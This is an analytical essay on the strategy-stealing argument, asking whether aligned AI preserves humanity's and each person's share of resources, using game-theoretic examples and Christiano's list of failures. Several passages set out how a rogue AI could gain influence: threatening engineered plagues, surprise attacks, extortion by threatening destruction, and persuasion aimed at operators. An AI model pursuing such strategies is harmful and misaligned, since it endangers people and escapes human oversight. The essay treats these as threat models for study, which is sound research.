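Value-neutrality preserves each value's share of resources, which is not necessarily the same as preserving each person's share. Hubinger's 2020 post gives the example of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in good shape. Suppose he has an AI that tries to do whatever he tells it but is much better at making money than at the rest. He might give it a lot of power because he doesn't realise that his other values will lose out in the long run, or because competition from companies with similar systems forces him to. Pichai could then keep his full share of the world's wealth while the division among his values changed completely.

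The reverse can also happen. Suppose that A cares only about art, while B and C both care only about preserving forests. 70 units of resources support art and 29 support forests. If B takes everything C owns, those totals stay the same, but C has nothing.

Christiano's 2014 essay also counts by values. He describes people and organisations as "soups of potentially conflicting values" and says that values control resources when someone uses the resources to serve them. Under his definition, one person's self-interest can be a value. If everyone cared only about their own interests, counting by values and counting by person would give the same answer. The more people share values, or are divided among several, the less a guarantee for values protects any particular person. Ensuring that C keeps 4% requires a guarantee for C, which neither Christiano's prediction nor Hubinger's definition directly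 provides.

### What the individual reading demands

C needs an AI system to keep its 4%. If only A can use a value-neutral procedure, C will fall behind, even if the procedure would have worked just as well for C's goals.

C's system also has to be about as good as everyone else's. If C's holdings grow at 7% a year and the rest of the world's at 8%, C's share halves in about 75 years. Small disadvantages could arise in ordinary transactions. In the simulated negotiations of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker AI agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. People may not notice such losses. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that they went unnoticed in a week-long office marketplace at Anthropic, where AI agents traded goods for 69 employees.

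Proposals for closing the gap differ in what they would preserve. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions baseline services and credentials that would let people's agents deal only with others of similar capability. Either could help C keep 4%. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers giving every user the same initial amount of a currency that AI agents would use to bid for shared resources. That would compensate people with weak agents, but it would give everyone equal purchasing power in that market rather than preserve their existing shares.

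The system must also be loyal to C. As explained earlier, developers and governments have reasons to make AI systems obey them. One commenter on *On owning galaxies* accepted that a chief executive might struggle to use a company's AI for his own ends without colleagues noticing, but asked whether it would be equally hard for the company to use it against the rest of the world.

Even with an equally good and loyal AI, C has to save at the same rate as others to keep its share, which is harder for people with little. Suppose all holdings earn 20% a year and each person spends 0.4 units on living. A earns 14 units and grows 19.4% richer. C earns 0.8 units, spends half of it and grows only 10% richer. C's share falls even though C spends no more than A.

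Finally, C's ownership must be secure. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that once AI systems outcompete people economically, humanity's whole stake in the future will depend on the survival of laws, contracts and property rights. For the individual reading to hold, these institutions must also protect C against A.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, gives a reason to think they could. He puts the value of all property in Alaska at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide it among themselves, and Alaskans couldn't stop them by force. Assadi thinks the states don't do this because everyone else would realise "I might be next", and people who expect to lose their property have little reason to work or invest. He cites Russia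 after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80%.

Assadi uses this argument to support giving AI systems property rights, so that they too would have something to lose if they expropriated humans. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that Alaskans are much like other Americans, whereas humans who produce nothing would be very unlike the AI systems doing all the work. Those systems could agree to dispossess only the unproductive. Assadi answered that newer models will eventually make each AI obsolete too, so it will become an unproductive owner itself and regret having set the precedent. The same reasoning gives A a motive to respect C's property, since under full automation A doesn't work either. But that motive is much weaker if A controls the strongest AI systems and doesn't expect ever to be dispossessed.

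## Which reading the strategy-stealing argument needs

C's 4% share has so far depended on an AI system that is both capable and loyal, and on laws that A chooses to respect. If the strategy-stealing argument supported the individual reading, C would have another reason to expect to keep that share, because ordinary competition would tend to leave everyone's share unchanged.

### How the two readings are related

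The individual reading implies the collective one, because if each person keeps their share of resources, those shares add up to the same total for humanity. The collective reading doesn't imply the individual one, since one person could take everything that two others own without changing that total.

If humanity's share falls, at least one person's share has fallen too. Any good argument against the collective reading therefore also counts against the individual reading, but a good argument for the collective reading doesn't necessarily support the individual one.

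The implication holds only if every person keeps their share. If an AI took all the wealth of the richest 0.001% and nothing else, 99.999% of people would keep their shares, but humanity would lose more than 6% of total wealth.

### Why a minority has no general guarantee

Taylor proves in Theorem 1 that for any number of players *n* and any ε > 0, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition of more than half the players can secure at least 1 − ε of the total in expectation.

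She proves this with such a game. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to *k*, where *k* is at least 1/ε. The most-picked number wins, with ties going to the lower number, and everyone who picked it splits the total equally. A majority coalition can draw a number at random and have all its members pick it, so its number always wins. Outsiders can only guess, and each has a 1/*k* chance of guessing right. An outsider who guesses right splits the total with more than half of the players, and so gets less than 2/*n* of it. There are fewer than *n*/2 outsiders, so together they can expect less than 1/*k* of the total.

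Suppose 99 people and one AI play this game with the numbers from 1 to 1,000. If all 99 people agree on a secret number, the AI can expect only 0.001% of the total. But 51 of the people could also agree on a number without telling the other 48. Those 48 and the AI make up 49% of the players, but together they can expect less than 0.1% of the total. Humanity's share has risen above 99%, although 48 people have lost almost everything.

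The trick requires secrecy, since an outsider who learned the number could pick it and get as much as any insider. The theorem shows only that equal options are not enough to protect a minority in every game. Minorities do well in some symmetric games, such as one that pays every player the same whatever they do. Taylor concluded that there was no point in looking for good general strategies for coalitions without a majority, and turned to majorities.

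If we count each unit in the example as one player, A alone is a coalition of 70 out of 100. Taylor's Theorem 2 guarantees large coalitions roughly their fraction of the total, so it guarantees A at least two-thirds, provided that A knows the other players' policies. It guarantees B and C nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees an individual a share only if that person already owns more than half of all resources, which nobody does.

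Real minorities may be in a worse position than those in Taylor's games, because a real majority can decide whose property to take. Her definition of symmetry excludes games with actions that refer to a particular player, such as choosing a partner by name or "confiscate C's property". The 48 people in the number game lose only because they don't know the number.

### What copying the AI secures for one person

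Theorem 2 looks more promising for individuals, because in the simplest case 99 people each copy the AI's policy and each expects exactly 1%. However, this result requires all 99 to copy it. A single person who copies an AI of the same size can expect to do as well as the AI, whatever the other players do, but both may do badly. In the number game, one of the 48 excluded people could perfectly copy the AI's way of guessing, and both would still end up with almost nothing, because the 51 insiders would take nearly everything.

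If the AI controls several players, the proof compares whole teams. Suppose an AI with ten players uses nine of them to help the tenth, who collects all the gains. A human team that copies this policy also has nine helpers and one collector. The theorem implies that the two teams can expect the same total, but not that the collector will share any of it with the helpers.

The players left over after humanity divides into teams have even less protection. The proof allows them to take any action but contains no guarantee for them.

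### Armstrong's colour game

Armstrong at first suspected that Theorem 2 had little content. Subtracting 1/*n* from every player's share turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum game, in which gains and losses cancel out. The theorem then seemed to mean only that a majority can avoid losing a symmetric zero-sum game. But he soon found that a majority can lose one, and a reader suggested a simple example.

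Five players each pick red or blue. Those who pick the less common colour win. Each loser pays 1, and the winners split the payments equally. Suppose an AI controls two players and three people control one each. The AI has one of its players pick red and the other blue. The colours are interchangeable, so there are only two cases to check. Either the people all pick the same colour, or they split two to one.

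| The three people pick | Each red player gets | Each blue player gets | AI's total | People's total | AI's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blue | +4 | −1 | +3 | −3 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 blue, 1 red | +1.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | 50% |

To convert payoffs into shares, we add 1 to each player's payoff and divide by 5. A loser's −1 becomes 0. When two players win, each winner's 1.5 becomes 2.5 divided by 5, or one-half, so the winners split the whole total. The three people hold 60% of the places but can't secure more than 50% of the total, even if they see the AI's choices before making their own. Theorem 2 guarantees them exactly 50%, so its guarantee can't be improved for a coalition of this size.

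If the three people agree to split their half equally, each gets about 17% instead of 20%. But two of them can do better by copying the AI. One picks red, the other picks blue, and they share whatever they win. The third person then faces two reds and two blues, so whichever colour that person picks becomes the more common one and wins nothing. The pair get 25% each, and the three people together still hold half of the total.

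The people's problem is that one of them is left over when they pair up, not that they are a majority. In a game with seven places, where an AI holds three, the four people could form two pairs. They would then get at least two-thirds of the total, more than their 57% of the places.

Armstrong also extended the game to larger groups by using as many colours as the minority has members. In the earlier case, where the AI controls seven of 1,000 players, suppose each of the seven picks a different colour. The people's best reply is to form 141 teams of seven that do the same, which leaves six people over. Six people can't cover seven colours, so none of them picks at least one of the colours. That colour is then among the least common, so the six always lose. The AI's team and the 141 human teams each get 1/142 of the total. Humanity's share falls only from 99.3% to about 99.296%, but the six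 people left over get nothing unless the others choose to share.

### What each version of the argument requires

Christiano's conclusion needs only the collective reading, that aligned AI preserves humanity's total share of resources. Even if one person owned everything outside the unaligned AI's 1%, the other 99% could still be used for things humans like.

In the comments on Christiano's post, alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that humans would probably keep at least 99% if they had solved the alignment problem, controlled 99% of resources and weren't fighting among themselves. On the collective reading, fighting among humans need not reduce their share by much. If A seizes C's 4 units, humanity's total doesn't change. Even if the fighting destroyed a fifth of everything humans own, they would have about 79 units against the AI's 1, or 98.75% of what was left. But if A paid the AI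 10 units for help, humanity's share would fall from 99% to 89%.

The copying route to the conclusion requires, more specifically, that each of Christiano's 99 groups keep its own share. This is the individual reading applied to groups instead of people. But the poorer half of the world's population, about four billion people, owns 2% of the wealth, so it would make up only two of the 99 groups if wealth is the measure. A group could keep its 1% while most of its two billion members lost everything to the other members.

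Christiano also suspects that matching sometimes works only for groups. He imagines a parliament whose obscure rules allow manoeuvres that favour some values over others. Members on the losing side can't necessarily copy those manoeuvres. They would need the option of setting up a neutral parliament instead, which a large group might have but a single member wouldn't. He is unsure whether this would work even for a group.

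Humanity can keep most of its share even if many groups lose theirs. Suppose 30 of the 99 groups lose everything, and the AI and the other 69 groups split it equally. The AI then has one-seventieth of the total, so it has about 1.4% and humanity has about 98.6%. If the AI gets none of what the 30 groups lost, humanity keeps 99%. The copying route is therefore sufficient but not necessary for Christiano's conclusion.

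His other route, in which a majority stops a minority from doing something harmful, needs no guarantee for individuals. It can even conflict with the individual reading. For example, the tax on savers that Christiano suggests would also fall on thrifty people, whose share would drop relative to that of people who spend more, unless the tax applied only to AI systems.

Hubinger's version requires every *goal* to keep its share. According to a comment under *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, strategy-stealing originally meant preserving a distribution of resources, but his thinking had moved some way towards preserving a distribution of values.

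The collective reading is too weak for this purpose, because humanity could keep 99% of the world's resources and spend nearly all of them on whichever goals its AI systems happened to serve best. The individual reading isn't enough either, as the example of Sundar Pichai showed. But if every goal kept its share, including the goals of any unaligned AI, human goals taken together would keep theirs, again because the total is the sum of the individual shares.

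Hubinger's requirement still matters when there is only one powerful AI. Humans then have no rival to match, and Christiano's comparison between the AI and 99 human groups doesn't apply. But the AI could still favour some of its operator's goals over others. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* presents this as an advantage of defining strategy-stealing for a single system.

### How much the theorems support

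Shawn Hu, who examined the different uses of the term, thinks that Taylor's theorems give Christiano's real-world claim only weak support. Theorem 1 describes a very specific game. Theorem 2 applies only to coalitions above a certain size and assumes that they know the other players' strategies. Real competition with AI may also not be symmetric, because a more intelligent AI could have options that no human group has. Even if people have an equally good strategy, they may be unable to find it, much as a proof that the first player can win at Hex doesn't show how to win.

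The restriction on size is the least troubling of these objections, because the argument begins with humans holding 99% of resources. On the objection about knowledge, Christiano expects aligned AI systems to find good strategies without needing to observe their rivals'. But the argument then depends on people having equally capable aligned systems.

Hu responds that meeting this condition would mean solving most of what people call the alignment problem, so strategy-stealing doesn't divide the problem into useful parts. Christiano also considers alignment the main obstacle, but he is interested in what could go wrong once people can build aligned systems. Shah wondered why humans who had mostly solved alignment would still face an unaligned AI, and suggested that someone might create one by accident or out of malice. If that is plausible, it makes sense to ask how much influence such an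 AI could gain.

Hu accepts part of the idea. Success in a competition often depends on one resource that everyone knows how to use, such as money or computing power. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, the player with the higher income usually wins in the long run. People in such a competition don't need to copy a rival's secret plan, because they already know which resource to gather.

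Another gap is that Taylor's games have a fixed total. Lukas Finnveden pointed out under Christiano's post that this isn't true of the real world, where groups can destroy resources or decline to contribute to things that benefit everyone. For example, small groups have less reason to spend resources on reducing the risk of extinction, but they benefit from the reduction as much as large ones. Suppose that A spends 10 units on this and nobody else contributes. The total falls to 90 units. A's share drops from 70% to 67%, C's rises from 4% to 4.4%, and the AI's rises from 1% to 1.1%. Doing this once hardly affects humanity's share, but the AI's share would grow steadily if humans had to keep contributing and it never did.

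Part of Theorem 2 still holds when the total isn't fixed. If 99 people and an AI independently follow the same policy in a symmetric game, each expects the same amount, so the people together can expect 99% of the total. But if the policy is destructive, that total may be very small. People might then reasonably refuse to copy the policy, and if they do, the theorem no longer guarantees their share.

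Hu's criticism weakens the case for the collective reading, because that case depends on real competition resembling Taylor's games. It doesn't help the individual reading, because a general guarantee for minorities would have to hold in every symmetric game, so even one artificial exception refutes it. But Theorem 1 can't show that humanity could stop a real AI, since that would require the world to resemble the number game in the relevant respects.

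The individual reading needs a stronger premise than Christiano's, namely that any holder can match any other's rate of return, whatever their sizes. If A can turn each of its 70 units into ten, C must be able to do the same with each of its 4. Christiano doesn't assume this, and his view that a minority can't always copy a majority counts against it, since C's 4 units are a small minority next to A's 70.

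## Whether people can match one another's strategies

Humanity's share depends on whether people, taken together, can match AI systems that no human controls. C's share also depends on whether C can match A.

Christiano was mainly comparing people with unaligned AI when he listed his eleven possible failures, but most of these failures could also put some people ahead of others. The judgements about this in the table's last column are not Christiano's.

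| Failure | What goes wrong | Can it put some people ahead of others? |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build capable AI systems but can't get them to work for their operators. | Only if some people's systems are aligned and others' aren't |
| Human fragility | People have to stay alive, so a rival that doesn't need them can threaten their lives. | A little |
| Unity and coordination | AI systems with precisely stated goals can pool resources more efficiently than people can. | A little |
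| Institutions | Some agendas are easier than others to build an effective organisation around. | Yes |
| Drift between generations | Later generations don't share the aims of earlier ones. | Yes |
| Persuasion as an attack | A rival changes what the operator wants instead of fighting the operator's AI. | Yes |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to talk people into than others. | Yes |
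| Bargaining | A holder willing to wreck everything can extract concessions. | Yes |
| Recklessness | A holder who doesn't mind risking the world's destruction has profitable options that others lack. | Yes |
| Other preferences | People spend on their own lives as well as on the future, and have scruples about how they get rich. | Yes |
| Simulations | Part of our influence might run through simulated civilizations like ours. | Unclear; Christiano sees no obvious way it breaks the assumption at all |

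### Where people differ from AI systems

If nobody could align an AI system, A, B and C would all lose out to rogue AI, and none of them would necessarily gain relative to the others. Alignment would affect how resources are divided between people only if some had aligned systems and others didn't, for example if A's system were reliable while C's covertly pursued some other goal.

Human fragility affects everyone too. An AI that does what C wants needs C alive to say what that is, but an AI that maximizes paperclips doesn't need anyone to survive. The second AI could therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or by wrecking the ecosystems that people rely on. Christiano adds that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which may be a greater or smaller weakness than human fragility. In an extreme case, people could go into cold storage until their AI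 systems revived them, but he thinks this almost certainly won't be necessary. Richer people can protect themselves more easily. If a safe shelter costs 2 units, A can buy one with 3% of A's holdings, but C has to spend half of C's.

The coordination problem arises because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. AI systems with explicit goals can agree on an explicit compromise and then act as one. They might form a very efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 others to compete with it. A large group of people with a shared written creed could in theory gain the same advantage over everyone else, though Christiano doubts this would be a major force.

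### Where people differ from each other

Persuasion can hurt C in two ways. A rival can try to persuade C directly, and C can prevent this only by refusing to talk to people except under tightly controlled conditions, which few would accept. Or C's values may spread less easily than other people's. Christiano imagines a world where it is easier to convince people to maximize the complexity of the universe than to pursue subtler aims. People with the simple ideology could then gain influence by recruiting others, a strategy nobody else could copy. He credits Wei Dai with emphasizing this problem and thinks it matters more than fragility, because it arises even before powerful AI exists.

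In Christiano's bargaining example, 99% of agents hold value X and 1% hold value Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The X-agents can't copy the threat, and Christiano says he could imagine this being a big deal. The Y-agents in the example could be people. If C could make such a threat believable, C's share might rise from 4% to 50%, taken from A and B, without changing humanity's total.

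Christiano is less worried about recklessness. He thinks extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it, but he doubts they are rare enough to make accidents the greater danger. In the comments, he agreed that people who *want* a barren universe also have an advantage over those who don't.

Differences in saving probably matter most in ordinary life. Christiano notes that if an AI with 1% of resources spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of what they have, the AI could end up with around 10% of the influence (9.2%, to be exact). But people also differ from one another in how much they save. Suppose A and the rogue AI put everything they have into the future, while B and C put in a tenth. A, the AI, B and C then contribute 70, 1, 2.5 and 0.4 units respectively. Humanity still has 98.6% of the total,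 but C's share has dropped from 4% to about 0.5%.

The two remaining failures matter more on the individual reading than they do to Christiano. He gives the example of a 16th-century noble, who can do little to fulfil very specific wishes about the distant future but only has to wait if he wants later generations to get what they want. Christiano leans towards the patient attitude, and is perhaps a tenth as worried about drift between generations as about other changes in values. That attitude is easy to hold if you care only about humanity's share, because it doesn't matter whose descendants end up with what. He also thinks institutions are worse than people at defending their own interests. A company of 10,000 may be much cleverer than any individual, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. However, that influence goes to the company's owners and staff, and A owns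 more companies than C does.

### Wei Dai's button game

In April 2026 Wei Dai posted a small game to show why strategy-stealing can fail even among players who care only about outcomes. The game has two players, here called Ana and Ben, and at most one of them can win.

| Outcome | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wins | 3 | 0 |
| Ben wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Ana would rather win, but she thinks a world run by Ben is two-thirds as good. Ben sees no value in a world run by Ana.

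Ana moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that Ana wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. Surrendering gives Ben the win. If Ana passes, Ben gets the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if he presses. If he passes as well, each player has a 50% chance of winning.

We can solve the game by starting with the last decision, a method called backward induction. When Ben has the button, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so he will press. Ana can work this out in advance. If she passes, Ben has a 60% chance of winning, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her. If she presses, she has a 60% chance of winning, which is worth 1.8. She will surrender, because Ben then wins for certain, which is worth 2 to her.

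She has the same options as Ben and gets to use them first. She loses because she cares what happens if she doesn't win. If she valued Ben's victory at 0, as he values hers, she would press the button and win 60% of the time. If instead Ben valued her victory at 2, both players would pass and each would have an even chance of winning, which would be worth 2.5 to each.

Taylor's theorems require a unit-sum game, and Wei Dai attributes the result to this game not being one. A small change to the rules supports him. Suppose that pressing the button carries a 40% chance of the other player winning instead of mutual ruin. Someone then always wins, so the game is unit-sum. Pressing is now worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 to Ana, compared with 2.4 for passing and 2 for surrendering, so she presses. Her concern for Ben makes her lose the game only when pressing risks mutual ruin.

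No one in the original game does anything destructive, and no other outcome would be better for both players, so coordination can't prevent Ana's loss. Her loss would reduce humanity's share if Ben were a rogue AI, but if Ben is another person, it counts only against the claim that aligned AI preserves each person's share.

### A contest for a second galaxy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Wei Dai had mentioned as someone who takes strategy-stealing seriously, replied that the contest would be mostly unit-sum if people had almost completely solved alignment. He was taking the view of *longtermists*, who care chiefly about the very long run and so mainly want resources that will last for billions of years. The amount of those resources is roughly fixed. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything it reached. Someone with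 few resources might be able to trigger it. He also agreed that matching a rival could require unpleasant measures, such as living in a sealed bunker with little exposure to outside ideas.

Wei Dai answered that settling space looks more like a tragedy of the commons, in which competitors ruin what they are competing for. Greenblatt thought this possible but unlikely. As he understood it, a tiny fraction of one's resources would be enough for an enormous number of probes travelling at close to the maximum speed, so using more wouldn't help. He said he hadn't looked into it seriously.

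Physics gives him some support. A probe needs about three and a half times as much energy to reach 99.9% of the speed of light as to reach 99%, and the extra speed shortens the journey by less than 1%. Wei Dai accepted a similar point from another commenter, but replied that a competitor could probably still gain by sending more ships, including warships, and offered a simple model.

Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some amount *c* of its holdings on the effort and wins a fraction of the second galaxy equal to its fraction of the total effort. Player 1 therefore ends up with

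(0.5 − *c*<sub>1</sub>) + *c*<sub>1</sub> / (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>)

To find Player 1's best choice, we set the derivative with respect to *c*<sub>1</sub> to zero, which gives *c*<sub>2</sub> / (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>)² = 1. The players are in identical positions, so we can set *c*<sub>1</sub> = *c*<sub>2</sub> = *c*. The condition becomes 1/(4*c*) = 1, so *c* = 0.25. Each player burns half of what it owns, gets half of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy without a race, each would have had 1.

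The race wastes a quarter of all resources, but each player still has 50% of what is left. In this model, a race between equals reduces how much people have but not their shares.

The result is different when the players are unequal. Suppose a united humanity owns 99% of the first galaxy and a rogue AI owns 1%. By the same formula, the AI burns everything it has, 0.01 galaxies, and humanity's best reply is to burn 0.09. The AI wins a tenth of the second galaxy, and its share of everything that remains rises from 1% to about 5%. Humanity could prevent this by splitting into 99 groups that each compete as the AI does. All 100 contestants would then keep equal shares, but together they would burn 99% of the first galaxy. In this model, matching the AI therefore preserves humanity's share but leaves it with 1.00 galaxies instead of 1.80.

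If Greenblatt is right about the physics, his reply would remove most of these problems, but only for people who share the longtermists' priorities. If C wants a comfortable life this century, C will fall behind a neighbour who saves everything for the year one billion, whether or not the contest between them is unit-sum.

### Values that favour expansion

Greenblatt and Wei Dai both expected most competitors to want resources for some further purpose. In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith worried about competitors that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, and he calls their values "locust-like". A paperclip maximizer gathers resources to make paperclips, but a locust might burn an entire galaxy just to reach the next one 1% faster.

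Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary waste. In the race for the second galaxy, both players would prefer to slow down, so they have a reason to make and keep an agreement. A locust has no such reason, because it wants to burn things.

Wei Dai's formula shows how this could work. Suppose Player 2 is a locust and burns its entire 0.5. If Player 1 does the same, they split the second galaxy equally and Player 1 finishes with 0.50. If Player 1 instead burns only about 0.21, it wins 29% of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.59, while the locust takes the other 71% and has more to burn in the next contest. Player 1 is able to match the locust's strategy but chooses not to, because doing so would destroy the resources it was competing for.

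The locust could be a person, a firm or an AI system. Carlsmith asks whether good *values* can compete, and he lists several other handicaps that follow from what someone cares about. Good people may refuse to lie or steal. They may object to a profitable strategy because it causes suffering that a less reflective rival never considers. They may spend resources protecting frail human bodies or keeping their own values from changing. Competition could also create locusts gradually, by rewarding anyone who starts to value growth for its own sake.

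Carlsmith concludes only that strategy-stealing "may well be false in important ways". Much depends on whether defenders have the advantage in space, since people who can hold a galaxy with few resources don't have to expand faster than anyone else. One commenter on the talk put the probability of a defensive advantage at perhaps 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating or becoming a locust. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but he is frightened by how much control it would take.

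### Whether the assumption is a reasonable default

Some readers think Christiano's list refutes his own conclusion. The post persuaded the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that the assumption is mostly false, because an unaligned force would have enough advantages to gain more influence than its share of resources would suggest, even under near-ideal conditions. After watching how people behaved in 2020, he doubted that conditions would be anywhere near ideal. Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes admired the details but would have ended the post by calling the assumption "more-or-less totally false" and not worth people's time. He pointed out that unaligned AI systems can cause wars, pandemics and food shortages that hurt people much more than they hurt machines. The precautions that keep aligned systems safe may also make them less capable.

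Another commenter compared the situation to a duel. If the winning strategy is to shoot first, it is too late to learn this after your opponent has fired. The commenter believed that with present technology, a rogue AI or a hostile human group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning by a surprise attack. That is a guess, but a decisive surprise attack is a type of strategy that nobody can copy in time.

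Christiano treats the strategy-stealing assumption as a "plausible default" in order to look for exceptions, and accepts that people might eventually abandon that default if they found enough of them. A commenter in the 2026 exchange defended the practice on similar grounds. In that commenter's experience, people who invoke strategy-stealing want to know the specific reasons it might fail in a given situation and how large each effect is, rather than taking it for granted.

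That defence works much better for humanity's share than for C's, because when one person gains at another's expense, humanity's total stays the same. The assumption could therefore be a good approximation for 99% of the world's resources even if it is a poor one for nearly everybody who owns part of them.

### Unequal access in 2026

People with the same values and the same willingness to take risks can still fail to match one another's strategies if they can't get the same tools. With the same tools, they can keep their shares even if they own different amounts. If A rents 70 computers and C rents 4, at the same price and running the same model, each earns the same return per unit and C keeps a 4% share. C falls behind if C pays more per unit than A, gets access later, or gets no access.

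The companies that build the strongest AI models can use them before anyone else does, and they hold some back or release them only to selected customers. How much C loses depends on whether C eventually gets each model. Suppose C always gets a model six months after insiders do, and better models gradually raise the annual return on investment from 5% to 25%, where it levels off. The insiders' total gain from the delay is about half a year's worth of the 20-point rise, so their wealth relative to C's ends up roughly 10% higher than it would have been, and stays there. But if the companies never release their best model, and investing with it returns even one percentage point more each year, C's share keeps shrinking.

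People also can't buy every use of computing power in small pieces. C can rent a few processors for an hour, but can't get a small fraction of a leading model by paying that fraction of its training cost. This puts C in much the same position as the hedge fund without engineers in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*. The natural way for C to get around the problem is to own part of a company that does the training. The next section discusses the related question of whether large investors earn more per dollar.

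It has been hard for the public to invest early in AI companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first institutional funding round in May 2021, according to Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*. Investors valued the company at $183 billion by September 2025 and at $380 billion by February 2026. Members of the public couldn't simply buy shares in those rounds. They could buy shares in Amazon or Google, which own stakes in Anthropic, but those are mostly bets on the two companies' other businesses. An investor who puts 1% of their wealth into something that grows a hundredfold roughly doubles that wealth, so even a small early stake can change people's relative shares of wealth.

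### An investment that Wei Dai turned down

In August 2025, in a comment on a proposal to spread ownership of AI companies widely, Wei Dai wrote that he had declined an invitation to join Anthropic's initial funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. By then, Anthropic was planning a round at $170 billion. He hadn't wanted to contribute to the risk of human extinction, or to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He later added that he had also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour.

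He called this a real-world counterexample to strategy-stealing. He asked how he could copy the strategy of a misaligned AI that benefits itself by doing something he considers unethical. In 2019, he had raised a more extreme version with Christiano, suggesting that an AI might gain resources by running processes that suffer, perhaps so that people with a conscience couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that an AI could do this deliberately, but he accepts in his post that strong scruples about how one acquires resources probably do violate strategy-stealing, unless the majority intervenes.

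Several people disputed whether Wei Dai's scruple required him to forgo the investment. One suggested that he could have invested and publicly said that he wasn't endorsing the company. Another replied that investors who criticize a company tend to be shut out of later rounds, and that anyone who owns a stake may lose money by supporting regulation. Jaan Tallinn, who is also worried about AI, did invest in Anthropic's first round. He said his policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent founders would have found the money elsewhere, but conceded that the criticism of his policy was fair.

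Tallinn's policy is close to Christiano's idea of gathering flexible influence first. Wei Dai had the same opportunity to invest and similar concerns, but his share fell relative to Tallinn's. Dai already knew the investment might pay and had decided against it, so an equally capable AI adviser wouldn't have closed the gap. Opening the round to everyone would have helped people who lacked an invitation, but not people who objected to what the company was doing.

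### What evidence would settle the question

The most direct test would follow people of very different wealth who use AI systems to manage their money, and compare their returns per dollar over several years. Equal returns would support the individual reading, at least for people who save at the same rate. If returns rose steadily with wealth or with early access to models, C's share would fall even if no AI system escaped human control. Researchers would also need to know how long companies use their models before releasing them, what large and small customers pay for the same computing power, and how much of an AI company's growth happens before the public can buy its shares.

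Researchers could measure asymmetric persuasion by randomly assigning volunteers to hear the same AI system argue for either simple or complicated values, then checking months later which values had lasted. Laboratory versions of Wei Dai's button game could show how often players who care about each other give way to players who don't, and whether AI advisers make this more or less common. The dispute over distant galaxies depends on whether extra ships win extra territory and whether defenders can hold what they have, which physicists can calculate only roughly.

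A study of returns would have to record the opportunities people refuse as well as the ones they never get, because otherwise someone like Wei Dai would appear in the data as just a poor investor.

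## What happens to individual shares when machines replace labour

Suppose C gets past all the obstacles described so far. C's AI system is loyal and as good as anyone's, C can make any investment that A can, and no AI owns anything for itself, so people own all the world's capital (machines, buildings, land and everything else used to produce goods, apart from human work). Humanity's share stays at 100%, but C's share can still fall because C, like most people, lives mainly on wages.

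### Losing income without losing wealth

An economy's income goes partly to workers (the labour share) and partly to owners of capital (the capital share). The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say the capital share in developed countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they argue that it will approach 100% under full automation. They use "full automation" to mean that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps even for high wages, but wages would make up a tiny part of total income.

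To see how this affects individuals, we can remove the rogue AI from the example and give its unit to C, so that A, B and C own 70, 25 and 5 units of capital. Suppose wages make up 60% of income today and all three people earn the same wage.

| | Share of capital | Share of income today | Share of income with no wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 48% | 70% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 5% | 22% | 5% |
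| Humanity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

The individual reading holds for wealth, since nobody's share of capital has changed. It fails for income, because C's share drops from 22% to 5%. C's income will still have risen if the economy has grown more than 4.4 times.

Growth doesn't help people who own nothing the way it helps people who own capital. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Their share of wealth can't fall much further, but they would lose nearly all of their share of income. They would also lose the usual way of acquiring capital, which is to save part of a wage.

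### Why accumulation used to correct itself

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in a 2013 book that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless redistribution, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

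He was wrong, in their view, because capital and labour have been complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is plentiful. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. So when rich people accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less, and the wages of the workers who use them rise.

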